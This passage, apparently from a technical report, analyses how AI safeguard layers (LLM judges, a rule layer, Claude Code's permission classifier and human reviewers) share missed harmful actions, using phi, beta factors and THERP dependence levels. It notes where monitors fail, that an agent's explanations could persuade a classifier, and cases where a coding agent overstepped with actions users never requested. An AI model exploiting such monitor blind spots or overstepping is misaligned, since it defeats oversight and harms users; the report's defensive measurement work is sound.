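| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The last row is based on only two joint misses, so its true value could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.8. The same formula gives about 2.6 for Kohli's nine judges, compared with 2 when their votes are averaged.

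Phi leads to the same conclusion. Median phi was 0.430 for the six pairs of judges and 0.014 for the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge. The correlation was significant for all six judge pairs and none of the rule pairs.

Using judges from different vendors helped only a little. Of the 61 actions Opus missed, Haiku also missed 35, GPT-5.5 missed 27 and the rule layer missed seven. Yang later added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, within the range for judges from a single vendor. This supports giving a different vendor much less than a full grade.

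### Why accuracy did not predict the benefit

Yang also measured what each extra layer adds to a stack of three judges. For each of the four ways to choose three of the four judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed and the extra layer caught, then added up the four counts.

| Extra layer | Share it misses alone | Extra catches, all four stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
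| Rule layer with additional cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge miss almost the same share of harmful actions when tested alone, but the rule layer adds about four times as many catches because the fourth judge mostly catches what the first three already catch. A layer's value to the stack depends on whether it catches the few harmful actions that the other layers miss, which its own miss rate doesn't measure.

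The clearest example is the cloud rules, which reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught no actions that the judges had missed.

The new rules also raised the rule layer's phi with every judge on one collection of cloud-related actions, from 0.10 to 0.15 with GPT-5.5 and from 0.18 to 0.27 with Sonnet. The number of joint misses did not change. Phi rose because the rule layer stopped making some of the mistakes that only it had made, so shared mistakes became a larger fraction of those that remained. This is a small measured example of Littlewood's worry that beta may rise as components improve. A developer who judged the stack by phi or beta alone would wrongly conclude that the new rules had made it worse.

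The blocklist illustrates the opposite mistake, which is overvaluing a layer because it works differently. A bad layer that works differently is better than nothing, but it contributes far less than a good one. This is another reason to report a layer's diversity score next to its own miss rate, measured on the kind of case the stack will face.

### How far the rule layer's result goes

The rule layer did well on two of the three collections partly because its developers already knew the cases. They had tuned the rules on one collection, and had written the other themselves and then added rules for cases that exposed a gap. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions on those two. On the third collection, which covers cloud services and similar systems that the rules weren't written for, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 53%.

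Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on risky code that another research team had collected. Every layer missed most of the 558 cases, with the rule layer missing 431 and the judges between 336 and 407. When the rule layer was paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. These pairs still overlapped less than pairs of judges did, but their phi was no longer near zero.

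Yang's counts don't prove independence even on the original collections. Before rerunning the judges, Yang set how close to unrelated a rule pair had to be to count as independent, and none of the four pairs passed because the data were too sparse. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, plausible values for the association ranged from negative to strongly positive.

### Who gets credit for asking a person

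GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person for review. The other four layers each did so between 2 and 17 times. Whether an escalation counts as a catch depends on what the reviewer does, and Yang's study had no reviewers. So Yang calculated every result twice, once counting escalations as catches and once not, and five conclusions changed.

| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
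|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its phi with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Actions it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Tests in which the rule layer with a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, though some, such as the drop from 21 actions to 13, are better described as changes of degree. The first is large, because it turns the most accurate judge in the stack into an ordinary one. When escalations count as catches, every change favours the judge that escalates most.

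An assessor who compares two layers' miss rates has to know how escalations were counted for each. If they count as caught, a layer could reach a miss rate of zero by escalating everything, even when nobody reads the escalated cases in time. This matters especially for a guard that forwards doubtful cases to a human reviewer, since counting these cases as caught assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

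### A judge that changed without notice

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 and recorded which model answered each call. Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. Twelve of these changes followed a refusal, but for 36 the only trace was the field naming the model that served the call. Anyone who hadn't saved that field would have treated all the answers as coming from one model.

The older model version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection but only 32% in the collection used to tune the rules. If the two versions had differed in quality, a comparison between those collections would have mixed the effect of the model change with differences in how difficult the actions were. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from the more common version, but this would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang dropped the plan and disclosed the decision.

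Yang reran the three Claude judges with fixed versions to check the effect. Individual results changed a lot. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95. Even the same version gave different results under different conditions. Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions in the new run, compared with six in an older one.

The overlap hardly changed. Pairs of judges counted as 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, and the rule layer paired with a judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18. This is encouraging for scoring dependence from design, because the overlap between layers seems more stable than their individual miss rates. But calculating a joint miss rate requires both, and an unannounced new version can suddenly change a layer's miss rate.

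### Where the two studies agree and clash

Both studies found far more overlap between learned safeguards than the multiplication argument allows. Both also found that difficulty explains a good part of the overlap, but neither could establish how much. Yang's estimates for the judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and how escalations were counted. Neither study can show how much of the remaining overlap comes from shared design.

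Yang considers the phi of the judge pairs similar to the 0.30 to 0.75 range in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. This similarity means little because the earlier version measured shared vulnerability under separate attacks, while Yang measured misses on identical inputs. The revised study also shows that a phi of about 0.6 can appear with no safeguard present.

The results conflict most clearly on safeguards that aren't learned models. Yang's rule layer was the most useful addition to the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected that, if different mechanisms were enough, their token-anomaly statistic, which uses no model, would be the most diverse member. Instead it let through as many attacks as no safeguard at all. The difference seems to be in how much each safeguard could catch, since Yang's rules recognised most of the harmful actions in two collections, while the statistic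 blocked almost none of its prompts. Both results fit a rule that a different mechanism should get credit only where it catches something. It is not known whether Yang's rule layer would do any better against an attacker who knew its patterns. Yang says that such an attacker could write actions that match none of them.

Other work from 2026 mostly supports the view that learned judges' errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models agree more when they are wrong. The paper also distinguishes errors that most judges share from errors that a smaller group shares. A single average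 phi or beta can't separate these two kinds of error, although they affect a panel's decision differently.

Yang left open whether errors would overlap less with a judge that isn't a general-purpose chat model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of learned judge, on grading against written criteria. Errors were still correlated across the two kinds of judge and across vendors. Possible reasons include shared training, reading the criteria too literally and disagreement among the human raters, but the data couldn't separate them. The evidence is modest because the study included only two decision models.

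The best result for combining learned safeguards comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a probe and a separate classifier could be more robust together than either alone, because the two seemed to pick up different signals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the middle-layer probe recognised 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the prompts from the long attack. That probe judged the prompt, whereas Anthropic's was trained specifically to follow the conversation while the model writes its answer. "A probe and a classifier" is therefore too coarse a description to score on a checklist.

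Cunningham and colleagues also have evidence against automatically giving credit for separate inputs. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier that read the prompt and another that read only the answer, and testers found 13 serious gaps in 695,000 attempts. The team then replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found two gaps in 226,000 attempts, about half the earlier rate. The difference could be chance, since the earlier rate would have produced only about four gaps, and the new classifier also used a larger model on the answers than the old system did. But there is a plausible reason for the change. Separating the inputs made each classifier worse at its own job, because some harmful answers look harmless without the question and some harmful prompts look harmless until the model starts to answer.

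## Evidence on human review as a layer

A human reviewer shares no base model, training data or vendor with a classifier, so a checklist would give the pair the maximum score for diversity. The reviewer can still miss the same cases as the classifier. The reviewer may see only the cases that a classifier or monitor has flagged, or may see every case but rely on the AI's verdict or summary. Some cases are hard for both people and classifiers, even when neither sees the other's decision. Depending on the problem, a developer can change which cases reach the reviewer, change what the reviewer's screen shows, or find a reviewer with knowledge the classifier lacks.

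### Cases that never reach a person

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, in which a classifier handles most approvals. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, but remained optional on the Enterprise plan at that point (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Harmless tools such as file searches and edits inside the project folder run without classifier review, and the classifier checks everything else. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks the user to decide.

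A dangerous action that the classifier allows therefore never reaches the user. As with the guard that refers cases to a reviewer, this dependence should be shown in the diagram of the stack rather than scored with a beta.

Manual approval is also missing as a layer wherever users have turned the prompts off. Anthropic reports that before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that allow practically any command. An assessor who counted user approval as a layer in those sessions would overstate the number of safeguards.

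What the stack loses by leaving the person out depends on what the person would have caught.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

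| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The figures 137 and 110 come from subtracting published counts. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their misses were unrelated, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands, but they actually missed 110.

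That difference is more substantial than it looks, because phi is 0.09 and can't exceed 0.14 at these miss rates. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were about a third as likely to refuse in the cases where human review could add protection.

Every tester saw the dangerous command and none saw the classifier's verdict, so neither the routing of cases nor the influence of a verdict can explain the overlap. Tiredness can't explain it either, because testers did worse as sessions went on while the classifier blocked the same share throughout. Case difficulty is the most likely remaining explanation.

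For these commands, the classifier alone lets through 11.0%, and adding a tester who reads every prompt reduces that only slightly, to 10.4%.

The result comes from the developer's own study, published to support a product change, and it probably understates what a careful user can do. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and they lacked a real user's main advantage of knowing what the request meant. On 52 real cases where Claude Code had overstepped, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change knows whether that included overwriting its history.

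A user's own review could be strongest where this classifier is weakest. The 52 cases can't show whether it is, because Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out any action that both the person and the classifier missed and that nobody noticed afterwards. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and the later post still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

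### The five levels in the THERP handbook

Nuclear engineers have a method for scoring how one person's error affects the next. It is part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in the handbook NUREG/CR-1278. The NRC published a draft with five levels of dependence in 1980 and the final edition in 1983.

The analyst starts with k, the chance that a person fails at a task when earlier failures have no influence. The analyst then chooses a level of dependence, and the formula for that level gives the chance of failure after the previous task has failed, which is the conditional miss rate. The table applies the formulas to a reviewer with a k of 0.05 who checks requests after a guard that misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful ones.

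| Level | Formula | Reviewer's miss rate after the guard's miss | Missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5.0% | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 9.8% | 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 18.6% | 19 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 52.5% | 53 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five formulas are really one:

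conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which rises from 0 at the zero level to 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The reviewer therefore catches a share (1 − a) × (1 − k) of what the guard missed. At high dependence (a = 1/2), with k = 0.05, that share is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%.

If two layers have the same miss rate, a equals phi. The low level therefore corresponds to a phi of 0.05 and the high level to 0.5. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus had equal miss rates when judging an agent's actions, and their phi was 0.43, slightly below the high level.

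The gaps between the levels matter because moving from moderate to high nearly triples the joint misses in the table. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gives no reason for the three middle values and recommends revising them when data become available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. THERP's values therefore have no better foundation than Humphreys' weights.

Yang and Park propose to estimate a from counts instead:

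a = (m − w × k) ÷ (w × (1 − k))

Yang and Park estimated the dependence between two actions from how often the first failed and how often both failed. They tried this on student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Across eight example pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. These figures are rough because each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Yang and Park also had to borrow a value from another method, 0.1%, for the probability of failing the second action independently of the first, although the students failed the first action in these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials. If the true probability were 10%, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to 11%.

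The same formula gives a degree of dependence of 62% for Anthropic's counts, somewhat above the "high" level. The classifier failed 116 times, the tester also failed in 110 of those cases, and the testers' overall miss rate was 86.4%. Because testers caught only six of the classifier's failures, any value from about 20% to 85% is plausible.

Reversing the order gives a very different result. The testers failed 910 times, and the classifier also failed in 110 of those cases (12.1%), compared with its overall miss rate of 11.0%. The degree of dependence is then 1%, which counts as zero dependence under THERP. Both results are correct, because a tester will probably fail when the classifier does, but a tester's approval barely helps predict whether the classifier will also fail.

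### What SPAR-H uses to choose a level

SPAR-H, a simplified method from 2005, keeps THERP's five levels of dependence. It assigns a level based on whether the same crew performed both actions, whether the actions were close in time and in the same location, and whether new cues arrived between them.

Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* that the dependence factors all help identify one cause, a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Long gaps and fresh crews don't guarantee independence, because an organisation can hold the same mistaken belief for years. Information can remove the dependence, but only if it changes what the operators believe.

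Whaley and Kelly illustrate this with a reactor losing coolant during a shutdown. Operators might disbelieve the instruments showing the water level falling, but if it fell far enough, the pumps would begin to malfunction and alarms would sound. Whaley and Kelly therefore set the dependence between the first failure and the later response at zero.

A review queue would contain some record of all four factors, but most of them are not meaningful when the first "operator" is a classifier.

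| Factor | What a review queue shows | Use for AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Same crew | Which person reviewed each case | Little, since a classifier is never the same person as the reviewer |
| Close in time | Times of the classifier's verdict and the review | Little for the pair, but useful for spotting a rushed reviewer |
| Same location | Whether the verdict and the case share a screen | Some, because a verdict on the screen can influence the reviewer |
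| Additional cues | Which information only the reviewer received | High |

The question about cues also helps a developer decide what to show the reviewer. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools from its input. Unlike the classifier, a reviewer who sees the tool output could check whether the agent had looked up the number of the job it wanted to cancel or had made it up.

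More text isn't always a better cue, though. Anthropic removed the explanations because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, and putting both kinds of text back worsened the classifier's results on one of the test sets. A persuasive explanation could mislead a human reviewer in the same way.

The chance of a second failure also depends on why the first one happened. Whaley and Kelly distinguish a mistaken belief, which makes the next error more likely, from a slip by someone who understands the situation, which does not. If a classifier lets a request through because its server timed out, that is something like a slip, and the reviewer's ordinary miss rate still applies. If it let the request through because the wording looked innocent, the reviewer may be misled too. A review queue would need to record the cause of each miss to tell these cases apart.

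Under SPAR-H, analysts also assign at least moderate dependence to a second checker and at least high dependence to a third, unless they document a good reason not to. The rule is meant for a checker who stands over the operator's shoulder, especially one who knows and trusts the operator. A person who approves an agent's commands as they scroll past is in a similar position, so moderate dependence is a more sensible starting point than zero.

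The NRC has since published a method that replaces the levels. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second task, then recalculates the chance of failing that task. This suits AI review fairly well, because a wrong verdict on the reviewer's screen changes the circumstances of the review.

### Reviewers who see the verdict

Measuring how an AI's verdicts influence a reviewer requires the reviewer's error rates both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an AI guard flags 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and marks the other 100 as safe. Without seeing the verdicts, a reviewer misses 20% of each group. With the verdicts on screen, the reviewer misses 5% of the requests the guard flagged and 60% of those it marked as safe.

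| Harmful requests missed | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| By the reviewer, of the 900 the guard flagged | 180 | 45 |
| By the reviewer, of the 100 the guard marked safe | 20 | 60 |
| By the reviewer, in total | 200 | 105 |
| By both the guard and the reviewer | 20 | 60 |

Showing the reviewer the guard's verdicts nearly halves the reviewer's miss rate but triples the joint misses. In THERP's terms, dependence rises from zero to high. Whether this makes the system worse depends on who decides when the two disagree. If the guard's block is final, 60 requests get through instead of 20. If the reviewer can overrule the guard, 105 get through instead of 200, so it was right to show the verdicts.

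The percentages in that example are invented. The closest real figures come from two different groups of people. An agent that proposes a command has in effect judged it acceptable, so the 1,053 testers were reviewing cases where the AI was wrong, and they erred 86.4% of the time. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all those prompts are harmless, users err at most about 3% of the time when the AI is right. The two rates suggest a strong habit of agreeing, but they don't show how much of it comes from trust in the AI and how much from wanting to get on with the work.

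*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with serious effects. A later test used an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

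*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study with a similar result. The 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and were confident even while they missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects. A passing test suite may suggest that code is correct, but it doesn't help if it would also have passed with the defect in place.

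These findings concern people checking whether work was correct. A safeguard reviewer instead decides whether an action is harmful, and this difference may matter. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most writing on human oversight relies on either controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual arguments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs is probably not enough, because AI systems make errors in patterns that such checks don't detect, and that people should supervise the agent while it works.

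### What approval rates can show

Anthropic has published two figures for how often Claude Code users approve permission prompts, 93% in its engineering post and 97% in the August 2026 post. It interprets such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

That may be right, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose ten of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. One user refuses all ten and 20 harmless ones. Another approves all ten and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, even though only the first user caught any dangerous ones. The increase from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that people became less careful, since a better agent would raise the rate too by proposing fewer commands worth refusing.

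The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything. But the 39% doesn't measure how well people notice danger, since a user may reject a plan simply because another approach seems better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

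### THERP levels, beta checklists and tired reviewers

THERP's formula suits human review better than the beta factor does. It takes the reviewer's miss rate as a separate input, so it can't produce the impossible results that beta gave for a guard and a monitor with very different miss rates. It also follows the order in which the layers act.

Choosing the dependence level is still the weak point. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 commands, and testers whose errors were independent of its errors would have caught about 16. THERP predicts 15 catches at its low dependence level and eight at its high level. The testers caught six, fewer than even the high level predicts. An analyst who answered SPAR-H's questions literally would have noted a different "person" with no shared beliefs and probably chosen a level near the bottom. An analyst using a beta checklist would have made the same mistake,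 because both methods score what two layers have in common, and these two seem to have shared mainly a difficulty with the same commands.

Neither method's dependence score includes how many cases a reviewer has already handled. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Under the formula for the share that a reviewer catches, (1 − a) × (1 − k), high dependence halves the reviewer's contribution, while this drop in refusals cuts it by more than two thirds.

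SPAR-H accounts for stress, time pressure and complexity through the base error rate, and Whaley and Kelly warn against counting them again as dependence. For an AI queue, this means k has to rise with the length of the session, and a single average value will overstate the reviewer's reliability late in the day.

The automated layers also affect the length of the reviewer's queue. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier misses 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions but stops 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first stage flagged, and the two together miss 17% of the dangerous actions and stop 0.4% of the harmless ones. If a developer sent every blocked action to a person, that person would see about 850 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and about 40 with both stages. The first stage alone misses fewer dangerous actions,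 but it would send the reviewer so many harmless ones that the reviewer would miss more of the dangerous ones among them.

AI systems with similar accuracy can require considerably different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

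*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the system. It also suggests planting known bad cases in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planted cases are a good way to measure k, including how it changes over a shift. They measure dependence only if they include cases the classifier has let through, since reviewers may catch obvious cases and still miss the ones the classifier misses.

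## What calibration would require

Planted cases show how often one reviewer misses something. To calibrate a checklist, developers need similar counts of misses for every layer in many stacks, and they have to decide in advance which numbers they will use those counts to set.

### The numbers to fit

A checklist turns grades into a beta using weights and limits. The weights set how much each scoring category contributes, and the limits are the betas assigned to the worst and best possible scores. Engineers chose most of these numbers by judgement. AI developers can copy the layout of the engineering tables but have no reason to copy the numbers.

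The upper limit is the easiest to measure. A developer can run two copies of one guard, with the same instructions, on the same harmful cases and measure what share of the first copy's misses the second copy repeats. That share should be close to 1, and any shortfall reflects how much chance affects the guard's verdicts.

The lower limit is much harder to calibrate because it describes rare events. Humphreys' table and its software version both go down to a beta of 0.001. To show with 95% confidence that a second layer misses no more than one in 1,000 of the cases that got past the first, a developer needs 2,995 such cases, and the second layer must catch them all. If the first layer misses 1% of harmful cases, that takes about 300,000 harmful cases, compared with Yang's 560. Until much larger tests exist, an AI checklist shouldn't offer a beta far below 0.05.

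Anyone who fits a table also has to state which adversary it applies to. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two attacks that led to opposite conclusions about whether the guard model or the refusal prompt was worth keeping. A new adversary would require at least new limits, and nobody has tested whether the weights would carry over.

Since layers have unequal miss rates, beta also needs a direction, from one layer's misses to the other's. THERP's degree of dependence already has one, so it can serve as beta here. If a monitor misses 5% of all harmful cases but 10% of those the guard missed, beta is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.053. This calculation removes the joint misses expected by chance, but it still counts those due to case difficulty as if they had a shared cause.

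### Every layer judges every case

A safeguard stack in normal operation doesn't produce most of the data that calibration needs. Suppose a guard misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and a monitor then misses 35 of those 100. The monitor never sees the 900 requests that the guard blocked, so the developer learns at most that the monitor misses 35% of the harmful requests that reach it. Two monitors that would perform very differently on the blocked requests could both give this result.

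| | Unrelated to the guard | Shares the guard's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 100 that passed the guard | 35 | 35 |
| Misses among the 900 that the guard blocked | 315 | 65 |
| Monitor's own miss rate | 35% | 10% |
| Beta | 0 | 0.28 |

Distinguishing these two requires the monitor's verdicts on the 900 blocked requests. In a calibration test, each layer therefore records its verdict and passes the case on regardless. The main model has to answer even the prompts that the guard would have blocked, so that the monitor has answers to judge. The developer needs to run this test in an isolated environment with simulated tools.

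Human reviewers can't judge every case, but a sample is enough. If a guard misses 185 of 18,500 harmful cases, the reviewer can judge all 185 and a random 185 of the 18,315 that the guard blocked. Each case in the random sample then counts as 99 cases when the developer calculates the reviewer's overall miss rate. The developer also has to mix in harmless cases, or the reviewer will soon learn to refuse everything.

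Yang's study shows several smaller ways a test can go wrong. The written descriptions of 126 of the 560 harmful actions contained a word that gave the danger away, so Yang blanked the descriptions before the judges saw the actions. Yang also gave the judges ten cases at a time, then had them judge 100 cases individually to check that the grouping hadn't changed the verdicts.

Labels need similar care. One of Yang's three collections started with 224 cases. A second person relabelled them without seeing the first labels and disagreed on 31, which the collection's builders discarded. Discarding them makes the labels cleaner but may also remove the ambiguous cases on which layers are most likely to err together. A calibration test should keep such cases and report them separately.

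Layers also need comparable settings, since any layer can miss less by blocking more. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions reserved for this purpose, but the safeguards blocked a different share of other harmless text. Developers should therefore count false alarms on harmless cases that resemble the stack's real traffic.

A test of independence should include at least one pair of layers that clearly isn't independent. Yang had planned to treat a phi below 0.30 as a sign that two layers were practically unrelated. All four pairings of the rule layer with a judge passed. But so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, even though the odds of one missing an action were 8.5 times higher when the other had missed it. Yang discarded the threshold, as the plan required. Without that pair, the four passes would have looked like proof of independence.

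Even after each layer has separately judged the same cases, the developer still has to attack the assembled stack, because a layer that rewrites a prompt changes what the next layer reads. If the measured joint miss rate differs greatly from the rate calculated from the separate verdicts, the fitted beta doesn't describe the deployed system.

### Why two layers are not enough

Distinguishing a shared-cause floor from a spread of difficulty requires results from three layers of the same kind, not just two. In the earlier example, with a beta of 0.46 and layers that each miss 10% of cases, the third layer would miss about 94% of the cases the first two both miss if there is a floor, and 65% if difficulty is spread out.

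About 15 joint misses are enough to detect a difference this large, which requires about 300 harmful cases at these miss rates.

Most real stacks probably lie between the two explanations, and small floors are much harder to detect. With a floor of 1%, the third layer would miss about 67% or 68% of the joint misses instead of 65%. Detecting that difference takes nearly 50,000 harmful cases.

More layers make a floor much easier to detect. With nine layers, the joint miss rate would be about 1.5% with a 1% floor and 0.9% without one, and roughly 2,000 harmful cases would show the difference. Few products have nine layers, but a developer with one guard could add eight others just for the test, all sharing whatever is supposed to cause the floor, such as the base model or the written policy. These figures treat the miss rates of single layers and pairs as known, so a real test would need somewhat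 more cases.

The third layer also provides an estimate of each case's difficulty, but, as in Yang's study, the estimate depends on which layers measure it. Stacks are comparable only if everyone measures difficulty with the same layers, chosen before seeing any results.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a developer claims a conditional miss rate of 0.05 and an assessor wants to notice if it is really 0.10. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there, in either direction, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The assessor then needs this many misses by the first layer:

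n = (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 185

If the second layer misses 5% of all cases on its own, this is the same as distinguishing a beta of zero from a beta of about 0.05.

Harmful cases that the first layer blocks don't count towards the 185. The better the first layer, the more harmful cases the test needs.

| What the test should show | First-layer misses needed | Harmful cases if the first layer misses 10% | Harmful cases if it misses 1% |
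|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional miss rate is 0.10, not the claimed 0.05 | 185 | 1,850 | 18,500 |
| Conditional miss rate is 0.05, not the assumed 0.10 | 239 | 2,390 | 23,900 |
| Two stacks differ, one at 0.05 and one at 0.10 | 435 for each | 4,350 for each | 43,500 for each |
| Rate is not above 0.05 (no joint miss allowed) | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| Rate is not above 0.01 (no joint miss allowed) | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |

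If the second layer catches all of the first layer's misses in a test, 59 is the smallest number of those misses that rules out a joint miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence. If the second layer missed 5% of the first layer's misses, the chance of it catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

This is the smallest useful test, but a good layer can easily fail it. A second layer with a true conditional miss rate of 1% catches all 59 cases only 55% of the time. The developer can instead plan for 93 first-layer misses and allow one joint miss, which gives the same confidence and raises that layer's chance of passing to 76%. The developer has to choose between these designs before the test, because adding cases after a failure until the result looks acceptable would no longer give that confidence.

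A layer whose own miss rate is 10% can't be expected to pass either version, even if its misses are unrelated to the first layer's. For such a layer, the assessor should compare its conditional miss rate with 10%.

### Variants of one attack

These numbers assume separate cases, and harmful test cases often come in families. If someone rewords one request 59 times and the monitor catches every version, the monitor may simply be good at recognising that request. The formula that converts correlated judges into independent votes works here too:

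separate cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants of each attack and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same attack. If the 185 misses consist of 37 attacks with five variants each and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 62 independent misses, and the test would need 555 misses to match 185 independent ones. If ρ is 0.9, 59 rewordings of one request provide about as much information as 1.1 independent cases.

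Repeated runs of the same request add less information than separate requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each request three times against unprotected Vicuna, with a phi of 0.62 between runs, so their 300 attempts carry about as much information as 134 separate requests. With samples of this size, their intervals for the phi between two safeguards had a median width of 0.34, which is too wide to tell moderate dependence from strong.

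Variants are still worth collecting because a real adversary will send them. The developer should state how many families the test contains and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single prompts.

### Why one stack cannot supply the weights

A test of one stack gives one set of grades and a few measured betas. A checklist with eight weights that add up to 100% and two limits has nine free numbers, so it could fit the results from nine stacks perfectly even if its categories had no predictive value. A common rule of thumb in regression is to have at least ten observations for each fitted number, or about 90 stacks here.

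Pairs of layers within a single stack would be poor calibration data. Yang's five layers form ten pairs, but all five read the same text and went through the same test, so every pair would get the same grade in most categories. A fit to those pairs could help calibrate diversity, but not separation, procedures or training.

Researchers have published joint misses for about four stacks of actual safeguards: Alotaibi and Ahmed's on two main models, Yang's, and Anthropic's classifier with its human testers. Panels of monitors or judges would add a few more on a generous count, but the total would still be far below 90.

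Developers could speed up calibration by deliberately varying their own stacks. A statistical plan called the Plackett–Burman design can estimate the effects of up to 11 two-way choices from only 12 arrangements. A developer could run 12 versions of a stack on the same cases, varying choices such as shared or separate inputs, one vendor or two, and one policy or two. The plan assumes that the effects add up, as an additive checklist already does.

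Experiments can't calibrate every category, because nobody can change a company's safety culture for an afternoon or give a new guard five years of service. A shorter checklist, limited to the choices developers can vary, would be easier to calibrate. It would also probably reflect the evidence more accurately than eight weights, five of which are guesses.

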